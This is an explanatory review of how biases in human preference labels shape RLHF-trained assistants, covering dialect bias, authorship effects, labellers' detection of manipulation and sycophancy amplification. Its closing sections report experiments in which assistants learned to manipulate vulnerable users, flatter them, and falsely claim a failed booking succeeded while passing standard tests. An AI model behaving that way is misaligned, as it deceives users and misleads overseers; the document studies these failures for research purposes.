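Dialect is an important case of style similarity because it is closely tied to group identity. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the US and Canada. They started with RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected answer. They then used grammar and spelling rules to translate 1,843 examples from what they call White Mainstream English into AAL.

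All 17 reward models were worse at identifying the preferred answer in African American Language (AAL) than in mainstream English. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, a user asked for their partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model scored a refusal higher when the exchange was in mainstream English, but scored an answer that gave the PIN higher when it was in AAL.

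The reward models also scored the AAL version of an answer 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations lower than the mainstream English version. Every model scored mainstream English answers higher even when the prompt was in AAL. An assistant trained on these scores would learn to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English.

The results were much less clear for text written by people. Mire and colleagues also tested reward models on 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets in AAL with mainstream versions written by human translators. Six models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the AAL versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. Awkward translation may explain part of the earlier result, since AAL-speaking linguistics students rated text from one of the two translation tools only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. But the tweet results are also hard to interpret, because reward models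 normally score answers to a prompt and the tweets had none.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) also cites evidence that artificial AAL understates the effects of real dialect, and uses tweets by native speakers instead. In its opening example, five of the six language models tested ranked "I'm going to stay in my room" above "Imma stay in my room" as the continuation of a tweet that reads "But I ain't doing no dishes".

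These were ordinary language models rather than reward models. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which may already favour mainstream English before it sees any preference labels. The dialect findings may therefore partly reflect that earlier bias rather than labellers' preferences. Labellers may also have had few chances to choose AAL, since Mire and colleagues found little of it in the preference datasets used to train these reward models.

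Labellers may still have marked down AAL because it was unfamiliar or because they looked down on it. Earlier research found that annotators were more likely to label AAL tweets as offensive. But Mire and colleagues had no labeller-level data, so they couldn't check whether people who speak AAL labelled differently from people who don't. Some of RewardBench's preferences were also set without a labeller choosing between the answers, by pairing a strong model with a weak one and assuming the strong model's answer was better.

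People also don't always want an assistant to sound like them. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans and asked another 228 to assess AAL text written by language models. Participants wanted to decide when a model should use AAL. They tended to prefer mainstream English as the default in formal settings and were more interested in AAL in less formal ones. Mire and colleagues cite another study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

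Labellers who all speak AAL might still prefer mainstream English for a cover letter but choose AAL for a message to a friend. A model of their choices would need to let the effect of similarity vary with the setting, because the average effect could be close to zero even if dialect mattered a great deal in both cases.

### Could style carry a group's opinions?

If labellers from different countries prefer different styles, a model trained on their labels might learn the style of a particular country even when every conversation is about something neutral, such as cooking. More surprisingly, the model might also pick up the group's opinions on subjects that never came up, which is sometimes called subliminal preference transfer. Style and politics correlate to some extent, so a model that learned to write like a certain group might also start to answer political questions like that group.

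Researchers could test this by training copies of one model on neutral conversations labelled in different countries, then comparing the copies' style and their answers to international opinion surveys. An informal experiment of this kind, using a very small model and a few hundred comparisons per country, found slight differences in formatting but no reliable shift towards the opinions of the country that supplied the labels. With so little data, the experiment could easily have missed a weak effect, and a small model may not have coherent opinions to shift.

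The difference in formatting is also hard to interpret. If labellers judge answers to their own prompts, those in different countries see different texts, and the trained models may differ because of the topics. Two training runs can also produce somewhat different models by chance. A useful control would split one country's labellers at random and train a copy of the model on each half's labels. If these copies differed as much as the copies from different countries, nationality would probably not be the cause.

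### Does it help to seem human?

Readers can also feel closer to a text, or trust it more, because of who they think wrote it. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) asked crowdworkers to choose between a text by a person and one by an AI model. The texts rephrased encyclopedia introductions, summarised news or argued for a position. Some crowdworkers saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels.

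Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used the same three conditions with 556 people. Their participants compared passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one short story in many styles, with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. These are the shares of choices that went to the AI's text:

| Task | No authorship labels | AI text labelled as AI | AI text labelled as human |
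|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| News summary (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Persuasive text (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |
| Literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |

For persuasive text, changing only the authorship labels moved the AI's share of preferences by 32 percentage points. Under a Bradley-Terry model, a nearly indifferent labeller pool would give the AI's text a score advantage of 0.77 when it carried the human label. The shift for literary style was smaller, at 13.7 points, even though the human label also named Queneau and his translator, which might have added prestige. Thirteen language models that did the same literary task shifted by 34.3 points, so replacing human labellers with models wouldn't remove this bias.

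Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, ran a different kind of experiment and found that authorship labels had almost no effect on persuasion. They showed 1,601 Americans a single AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told participants that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had, or nothing about its author. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose by about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (the 95% interval ran from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more).

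These results may be compatible because people can prefer a human author without finding the human's argument more convincing. Someone who learns a good reason to pay student athletes still has that reason after finding out that an AI supplied it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the authorship labels also had no significant effect on how accurate participants thought the message was.

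The side-by-side format probably matters too. Zhu's crowdworkers saw "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" next to each other, and without labels they had almost no preference between the texts in two of the three tasks. When people have little preference, a small bias can change many of their choices. Suppose a human label raises a text's perceived quality by two points on a 100-point scale, and people's impressions of the gap between two equally good texts vary with a standard deviation of four points. The text with the human label would then win about 69% of comparisons. A study that asked people to rate one text at a time might not detect a two-point difference.

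The labels also differed. Gallegos and colleagues described both the AI and the human author as experts, which may have reassured people who would distrust an ordinary AI model. Zhu's crowdworkers saw the two labels together and may have inferred that the researchers wanted them to consider authorship.

In ordinary preference labelling, both answers usually come from AI models, so an authorship label wouldn't favour either one. A bias could still arise if one answer sounds more human. Zhu and colleagues suggest that RLHF could then train models to produce whatever people associate with human writing. Their crowdworkers were poor at recognising human writing, guessing wrong about half the time for rephrased and persuasive texts, so the features labellers reward may have little to do with how people write. One such feature could be an invented personal story. An assistant that begins a reply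 about school meals with "As a mum of two" might win comparisons because it sounds like someone the labeller knows, even though the claim is false.

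## Can labellers recognise manipulation?

A labeller who sees "As a mum of two" in a chatbot's answer can mark the answer down for this false claim only if they realise it is false. Labellers must also recognise appeals to guilt, flattery and false urgency before they can penalise them. If labellers don't notice a technique, or notice it and don't mind, it can help an answer be preferred.

A reader can notice a technique without resisting it. One reader of the warranty answer, with its flooded kitchen and offer that closes tonight, might buy the warranty without feeling any pressure. Another might call the answer manipulative and buy anyway, and a third might expect it to persuade most people but be unmoved. Researchers therefore need to measure separately whether a text changes its reader, whether the reader thinks it persuasive, and whether the reader calls it manipulative, none of which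 a preference label records directly.

### Guessing which text will persuade

People who design public campaigns, for example against smoking, often choose between draft messages by asking a test audience which seems more persuasive. In 2018 O'Keefe reviewed 151 comparisons between pairs of messages to test this method. The message that people thought more persuasive was actually more effective in only 58% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance.

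An earlier meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007), seems more encouraging. It combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between people's attitudes and how effective they thought a message was, after correcting for measurement error.

Both findings can be right, because they answer different questions. Suppose three people read leaflet A about flu jabs and three others read leaflet B:

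| | Ratings of persuasiveness (out of 10) | Rise in support for flu jabs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflet A | 6, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Leaflet B | 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 5 |

Across all six readers, those who rated their leaflet higher also tended to change more (correlation 0.45). But leaflet A had the higher average rating (7 against 6) and the smaller effect (3 points against 4). O'Keefe has argued that this is why correlations between readers' scores can't show whether ratings identify the better message. A preference label is a choice between texts, so O'Keefe's 58% is more relevant than a correlation.

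Developers therefore can't measure how persuasive an answer is just by asking labellers to guess. The labellers in Dönmez and Falenska's study predicted which reply would change a Reddit poster's mind, and they may have done little better than chance. Training a model on labels that reward persuasive-sounding text also won't necessarily make it better at changing minds. Labellers might guess better with chatbot answers if these differ from each other more than two drafts of the same campaign message do.

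Research on AI-written text hints at the same gap. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues describe one study in which people judged political adverts matched to a personality type more persuasive than generic ones. In another, messages that GPT-4 had tailored to their readers weren't necessarily more effective than good generic messages. The two studies tailored their messages in different ways, so the contrast is only suggestive.

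People also tend to believe that others are more easily influenced than they are, which communication researchers call the third-person effect. In *A Cognitive Toolbox for Persuasion*, Garcia-Marques and Loureiro compared how people think features such as argument quality, expertise and attractiveness affect them with how they think those features affect others. They treated the difference as a sign of perceived bias.

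Labellers may well therefore give different answers to "Would this manipulate you?" and "Would this manipulate a typical user?" A labeller might penalise a countdown because it could fool somebody else, but reward flattery that they believe they can see through.

### Do people agree on what is manipulative?

Some researchers have asked people directly whether a text is manipulative. For *MentalManip* (2024), 17 college students read dialogues and said whether each contained elements of mental manipulation. Their agreement was 0.596 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Five students who answered a similar question for *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reached 0.429. By convention, both scores count as moderate agreement.

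These datasets can't show how recognition differs between groups. The *MentalManip* students, for instance, included 14 women and three men, so any gap between the sexes would depend heavily on the three men's labels.

Both datasets concern conversations between people. *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026) examined chatbot text for "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer users against their own interests. Its three authors independently checked 24 outputs from creative-writing tasks for five such patterns. Their agreement (kappa) averaged 0.387, ranging from 0.630 for policing the writer's tone to 0.111 for sycophancy.

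The score for sycophancy is misleadingly low, because the authors marked it as present in nearly every output. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose two labellers each say "yes" to 90% of texts. They would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If each had said "yes" half the time, the same 84% agreement would give a kappa of 0.68.

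*DarkBench* (2025), a test of dark patterns in language models, compared human labels with those of three models. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels on sycophancy in 89% of cases, but kappa was only 0.27, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 85% agreement. Kappa for sycophancy was 0.57 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.73 with GPT-4o. A developer could therefore get quite different sycophancy labels depending on which model they used.

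Some techniques are also easier to recognise than others. The students who labelled texts for *SELF-PERCEPT* found anger and shaming fairly easy to identify, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. A reader can recognise an insult from the words alone, but a denial is manipulative only if it is false, which the reader may be unable to check. Participants in the study by Liang and colleagues probably had the same difficulty with misleading true statements.

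Labellers' beliefs could affect these judgements too. Akbulut and colleagues measured eight manipulative techniques, and several of the definitions require a judgement about facts or fairness. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, and "othering and maligning" includes blaming a group unfairly. If an answer blames landlords for high rents, a labeller who agrees could consider it accurate, while one who disagrees could consider the blame unfair. The tendency to favour text that matches one's own views could therefore affect labels for manipulation as well as preferences, though nobody seems to have tested this with labellers whose views were recorded.

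Expertise may matter, but the evidence is thin. Akbulut and colleagues collected difficult cases, which were replies that an earlier automated judge had flagged as manipulative. Experts on manipulation and persuasion reviewed a small sample. Their agreement with laypeople was −0.046 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with the updated automated judge was 0.15. The team concludes that the judge may have captured a more stable notion of manipulation than laypeople had. But 0.15 is still very low, and the sample left out obviously innocent replies, which are the easiest to agree on. On clear examples, the judge matched the experts' labels 94.8% of the time.

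Labellers can agree more after discussing their disagreements. In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026), labellers looked for dark patterns on the websites of data brokers, which are companies that trade in personal information. Their agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.519 to 0.737 after discussion. They may have become more accurate or settled on a shared convention. The second batch of websites may also have been easier.

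### How much recognition is enough?

Labellers might not have to recognise manipulation very often to stop it from winning. Suppose a manipulative answer wins 60% of comparisons when the labeller misses the technique and 10% when they notice it. With $d$ for the share of comparisons in which they notice:

$$P(\text{manipulative answer wins}) = 0.6(1 - d) + 0.1d$$

The answer loses its advantage once labellers notice the technique in 20% of comparisons. If they notice it in 40%, the answer wins only 40% of the time.

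Labellers who recognise manipulation will mark it down only if they object to it. Some may still choose a manipulative answer because they approve of its aim. If those who notice the technique choose the answer half the time, and those who miss it choose it at least as often, the answer will win at least half of its comparisons however many labellers notice. Developers therefore need to know how labellers rate manipulation as well as how often they detect it.

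### Rating a chatbot that manipulates

Akbulut and colleagues collected ratings from people who had just talked to a manipulative chatbot. Their nine experiments had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave an opinion on a policy, an investment or a food supplement. Two-thirds then chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, and the rest read cards with one-sided arguments. Afterwards everyone gave their opinion again and could back it with an action, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

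Both versions of the chatbot had a hidden goal of moving people in one direction. One had instructions to use specific manipulative techniques. The other had no such instructions and was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. In the policy experiments, the automated judge found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's.

The extra manipulation made little difference to people's policy opinions. Among participants who started on the opposite side, about 49% switched sides after talking to the version told to manipulate, compared with 46% for the other version and 31% for the cards. The difference between the two chatbots was not statistically significant.

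People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to if it had maligned a group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These correlations don't show that appeals to guilt backfire, because a chatbot might use them only when somebody is already resisting.

These are participants' average ratings of the two versions, out of 5:

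| Topic | Statement about the chatbot | Given only the goal | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | It was helpful | 4.25 | 4.24 |
| Policy | It was balanced and objective | 3.70 | 3.50 |
| Finance | It was helpful | 3.90 | 4.06 |
| Finance | It was balanced and objective | 3.56 | 3.47 |
| Health | It was helpful | 2.71 | 3.16 |
| Health | It was balanced and objective | 2.48 | 2.64 |

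People in the policy experiments seem to have noticed something wrong with the manipulative version. They rated it 0.2 points lower for balance, which is unlikely to be chance with nearly 1,200 people in each group. They also agreed slightly less that its priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves (3.50 versus 3.64). Yet they found it just as helpful. Developers who ask labellers only which answer is more helpful could easily miss a problem that a question about balance would catch.

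In finance and health, people rated the AI version told to manipulate as more helpful. This is weaker evidence that they like manipulation, because the researchers counted manipulation techniques only in the policy conversations. In health, people also found the version not told to manipulate more repetitive and less engaging, which could explain its lower scores.

Each person rated a whole conversation with one version, so none of these ratings are preference labels. The difference might have been more obvious if they had seen a manipulative reply next to an honest one.

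### Flattering advice

Flattery is harder to resent than guilt or false urgency because it is pleasant to receive. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people got advice about conflicts with others from either a sycophantic model or a less sycophantic one. Those advised by the sycophantic model rated its responses as higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict.

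If somebody misses a friend's birthday dinner because of work, a sycophantic assistant might tell them they were right to put their career first, while another might point out that the friend had planned the evening for weeks. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. A user may therefore sincerely rate such a response as good advice without realising what it left out.

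The experiments measured willingness to make amends, which doesn't guarantee an apology. Some people in a conflict also have nothing to apologise for, so a drop in willingness isn't always a mistake. But ratings rose while consideration for the other person fell, and a preference label would record only the user's view.

### Ratings in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, which they sampled over a week in December 2025. Language models read the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to view users' data. They looked for three kinds of what the study calls disempowerment potential:

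- Reality distortion: the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for instance because the assistant confirms that the government is plotting against them.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands over moral judgements, for instance by asking whether they are a good person and accepting the verdict.
- Action distortion: the user lets the assistant make personal decisions, such as what to write to a partner, and follows its script.

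Claude Opus 4.5 graded each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations. However, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion.

The researchers report that over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of a human's grade. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation except those a human graded as severe.

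To find out how users felt about such conversations, the team graded more than 500,000 others that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern was consistent across topics, so the subjects discussed don't fully explain it.

The team also looked for signs that this potential had been realised. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average. Those who seemed to have judged or acted against their own values gave far fewer. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted, then come back to say "it wasn't me".

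The study didn't follow the same users over time, so it doesn't show that people see through bad advice once they have acted on it. The way the researchers identified these cases also affects the ratings. They often identified action distortion by the user's expressions of regret, and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. Conversely, signs of a false belief included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which people are unlikely to combine with a thumbs-down. The count misses anyone who regretted a message but never told Claude.

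Other reasons for caution are that only some users leave ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Disempowerment potential is also broader than manipulation. Many of these users had asked for a verdict or a script, so Claude may not have used any technique that bypassed their judgement.

Users' approval of disempowering replies doesn't necessarily carry over into a reward model. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested an Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such replies. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 replies barely changed the share that were disempowering.

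### Could the high ratings reflect a real benefit?

Someone who freezes when writing to an angry sister may be much better off with a script. Comfort after a bad day is valuable even if it teaches the person nothing. Sharma, McCain and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. If so, users who give such conversations a thumbs-up may be reporting their own interests quite accurately.

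A rating given during or just after the conversation can't settle this, but later outcomes can help. *Who's in Charge?* cites two randomised trials, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, that followed AI users over a longer period. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being or psychosocial health. Yet according to the title of Luettgau's paper, people "readily follow personal advice from AI". People's willingness to follow advice is therefore weak evidence that it helps them.

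These trials don't show that highly rated advice does harm. They didn't specifically test manipulative or flattering replies, and a script that gets someone through one difficult evening could be useful even if it doesn't change their well-being a month later.

Consequences for other people are a different kind of check. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the friend who planned the birthday dinner is affected by the advice but does not rate it. Even if flattery made users happier, someone else would be worse off if it led them not to apologise.

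The DeepMind experiments can't answer the question. The funds and supplements were fictitious and each choice involved a trade-off, so researchers couldn't check whether a participant who moved money into the riskier fund had made a mistake. Researchers could test this better by asking users to rate the same advice again after a few weeks, and asking the other person in the conflict how it turned out.

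### Are some people easier to influence?

The DeepMind study found large differences between countries. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 were statistically significant. The UK and the US differed significantly in only 5 of 12. Indian participants were more likely to take action in support of a policy or a supplement, even though their existing beliefs were less likely to strengthen.

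This doesn't establish that Indians are more susceptible to a manipulative chatbot. The comparisons pooled the experimental conditions, so they appear to include people who had only read cards. Participants in one country may be more willing to sign petitions whatever they have read. The policies and the sums of money also differed between countries. To isolate susceptibility, researchers would need to compare how much the chatbot added to the effect of the cards in each country.

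Prior attitude is just as hard to interpret, because the policy experiments set very different thresholds for opponents and supporters. An opponent at 49 on the 100-point scale could switch sides by moving two points, whereas a supporter at 60 had to reach 80 to count as strengthened. Compared with the cards, the manipulative chatbot roughly doubled the odds that an opponent would switch sides, but raised the odds of a strengthened belief among supporters by only 46%.

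The team also asked participants about their AI literacy and attitudes to AI, but published comparisons only by country, topic and condition. These don't show whether age or experience with AI makes a difference. Cheng and colleagues suggest that anyone can be susceptible to sycophantic advice, not just vulnerable people or those who know little about technology, though some people could still be more susceptible than others.

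In the Claude conversations, signs of disempowerment became more common as users seemed more vulnerable, more attached to the assistant or more inclined to treat it as an authority. But the same model graded both the user's state and the disempowerment from the same transcript, so a remark such as "you know better than me, tell me what to do" could easily count towards both.

Even a real difference in susceptibility wouldn't prove that labels are biased. Suppose the guilt in the warranty answer changes the minds of 50% of one group of labellers and 30% of another. If those labellers choose the answer 70% of the time and the rest choose it 40% of the time, it wins 55% of comparisons in the first group and 49% in the second. The 20-point gap in susceptibility produces a six-point gap in labels. If labellers whose minds were changed chose the answer as often as the rest, there would be no gap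 in labels.

Labels can also differ between groups that are equally hard to influence. A labeller who would never buy the warranty may still choose the guilt-laden answer because it sounds caring. An assistant trained on that choice would then talk to users who are easier to influence than the labeller, whether or not it learned to target them. To link susceptibility to biased labels, researchers would have to measure people's beliefs before and after they read the answers, and record which of those answers the same people choose.

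## How does a bias in the labels change the trained model?

A bias of a few percentage points towards agreement or flattery in the labels may change the trained model a great deal or hardly at all. The effect depends on how strongly the developer optimises against the reward model and on what the language model tended to write before this optimisation. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues proved theorems that trace how a bias passes from the preference labels to the reward model and then to the trained model.

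### How optimisation amplifies a habit

Take the parent who believes that sugar makes children hyperactive. Suppose that before RLHF a model agrees with this parent in 30% of its answers and corrects the mistake in the other 70%. During RLHF, developers usually reward high scores but also penalise the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. If training balances the two perfectly, the probability of each possible answer $y$ becomes:

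$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the optimisation strength, which is larger when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker. $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its score. If one answer scores a point higher than another, a strength of 1 multiplies its probability relative to the other's by 2.7, and a strength of 5 multiplies it by 148.

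A habit such as agreement becomes more common if the answers that show it tend to get larger multipliers. Shapira and colleagues express this as a covariance:

$$\text{change in the share of agreeing answers} = \frac{\text{Cov}(g,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

Here $g$ is 1 for an answer that agrees with the parent and 0 for one that corrects them. The covariance is positive if the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average multiplier than its corrections. If the multiplier averages 2 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2 − 1) = 0.21, and $Z$ is 1.3. The share of agreeing answers then rises by 0.21/1.3, or 16 percentage points, from 30% to 46%.

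The starting model matters because of the product 0.3 × 0.7, which shrinks as the model becomes more certain. If the model had agreed with the parent only 1% of the time, the same multipliers would have raised that to about 2%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model barely changes if it is confident in its own knowledge regardless of what the user believes. But a multiplier of 100 would still take the model from 1% to 50%.

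### From labels to a score gap

Labellers can create this covariance only when they compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one. Comparing two agreeing answers helps the reward model to rank them against each other, but gives it no reason to favour agreement over correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore summarise the labellers' bias with an average log-odds tilt over mixed pairs:

$$B = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P}{1 - P}$$

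$P$ is the probability that a labeller from the pool prefers the agreeing answer in a given pair. The average covers all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, weighted by how often the starting model writes each one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels exactly and there are enough labels, $B$ equals the difference between the average scores of the two kinds of answer. A positive $B$ then means that weak optimisation makes the model more sycophantic.

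$B$ can be negative even when labellers prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose that 90% of the starting model's agreeing answers are mild and win 60% of their comparisons with corrections. The other 10% tell the parent to cut out fruit and milk as well, and win only 1%. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the mild answers and −4.60 for the extreme ones, so the tilt is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, and the average agreeing answer scores lower than the average correction. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the majority is, if the rare defeats are lopsided enough.

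Even with a negative tilt, agreement can rise if the developer optimises strongly, because the model can drop the extreme answers and keep the mild ones. In this example, agreement rises from 30% to 75% at a strength of 5. Conversely, Shapira and colleagues construct a case where agreeing answers score higher on average, but strong optimisation favours correction because a few corrections score very highly. An auditor who compares only average scores could therefore predict the wrong direction.

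When labellers disagree with each other, their pooled choices may not fit any single set of scores. In a four-answer example from the paper, the tilt is 0.32 in favour of agreement, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores favour correction by 0.07. Shapira and colleagues show that the scores will favour the same side as the tilt if the tilt exceeds a threshold based on the reward model's error. If every preference probability lies between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by two percentage points on average, the threshold is 0.02/(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.22.

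### How the pool changes the outcome

An invented example shows how much the choice of labellers could matter. Suppose labellers who share the parent's mistake prefer the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and other labellers prefer it 30% of the time. All agreeing answers have the same score, and so do all corrections. The starting model agrees 30% of the time, and the optimisation strength is 5.

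If 60% of the pool shares the mistake, the calculation runs as follows:

- The agreeing answer wins 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60% of comparisons.
- The score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.
- Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{5 \times \ln 1.5}$, which is 1.5⁵, or 7.59.
- The trained model agrees with the parent 0.3 × 7.59/(0.3 × 7.59 + 0.7) = 76% of the time.

The table repeats this for other pools and strengths.

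| Labellers who share the mistake | Comparisons won by the agreeing answer | Score gap | Trained model agrees, strength 1 | Strength 5 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 60% | 0.41 | 39% | 76% | 96% |

Between the first and last rows, the labels shift by 15 percentage points, but at a strength of 5 the trained model's behaviour shifts by more than 60. Strong optimisation pushes the model towards whichever answer the pool prefers, even if the preference is slight. At a strength of 1, a model that started out evenly split would end up choosing the last pool's preferred answer 60% of the time, the same share as in the labels.

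This example simplifies real training. Scores vary within each kind of answer, as the extreme advice about fruit and milk showed, and training algorithms only approximate the ideal formula. The strength of 5 is also arbitrary. The biggest simplification is probably that the reward model learns from many labels on this exact question. In practice it has to generalise from other prompts, so a misconception about sugar might have little effect unless labellers share many of the misconceptions that users bring up.

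Some developers skip this kind of training and instead have the model write several answers, then keep the one that the reward model scores highest. This method, called best-of-N, depends only on how the answers rank. In the sugar example, if 41% of the pool shares the mistake, agreeing answers score very slightly higher. A model that writes four answers then returns an agreeing one whenever it has written at least one, which happens 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). If 39% of the pool shares the mistake, corrections score slightly higher, and the model returns an agreeing answer only when all four agree, which happens less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴). The jump would be smaller if the scores overlapped, but a tiny bias can still matter a lot if it affects most pairs in the same way.

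### Do existing reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models score agreement with a mistake above a correction. They used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy test set. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenges the assistant's first answer by asking whether it is sure.

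For each prompt, the team generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones by giving a language model hidden instructions either to support the user or to be accurate. They scored all 128 with three public reward models, which had about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average score than the correcting ones. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the assistant.

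The reward models favoured correction on most prompts. The 30–40% figure counts every prompt with a positive gap equally, however small the gap, and a prompt with no real gap has an even chance of being counted. An assistant trained with these models therefore wouldn't necessarily accept that share of users' mistakes.

To test whether the gap predicts behaviour, the team split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As the number of candidate answers grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on the rest. This matches the theory but isn't very surprising, because the same reward model measured the gap and chose the answers. The result is still useful because a gap measured on answers written to instructions also held for answers that another model wrote freely. A version of that model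 trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version trained without RLHF.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden instructions may also have made the agreeing answers sound more encouraging or assertive, and they didn't control for length or tone. Some prompts don't involve a mistake, such as one where the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. Companies may also use much larger reward models than the ones tested. The tests can't show whether labellers' own beliefs caused any of the gaps.

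### When only a few users reward bad advice

Labellers with good judgement can outvote the rest only if everyone's labels affect the same answers. Suppose every user asks whether sugar is making their child hyperactive. The 2% who want to hear yes prefer the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and the others prefer it 30% of the time. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, the agreeing answer wins 31% of comparisons. With the same starting model and a strength of 5, the trained model gives that answer less than 1% of the time.

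Now suppose something in the prompt shows which kind of user is asking. The 2% who want agreement and the other 98% then rate answers to different prompts, so the 98%'s ratings don't affect the answers the 2% get. The trained model agrees with 99.8% of the users who want agreement and 0.6% of the others. Its average across all users is only 2.6%, so an overall test of sycophancy would look reassuring.

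*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of targeting in experiments with simulated users. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained assistant. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The team retrained the assistant on conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and repeated this for several rounds. Their method learns directly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without a separate reward model. They argue that other training methods would lead to similar behaviour, because the problem lies in the feedback.

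In one scenario, users told the assistant about a temptation, such as taking drugs. The researchers described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and others as independent. The gullible users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the assistant learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't say outright that the users were gullible.

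In another scenario, the assistant had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the error. They tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to put users off with questions such as whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely detected the change in the assistant, even when every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. When only 2% of users did, the trained assistant scored about the same as the original.

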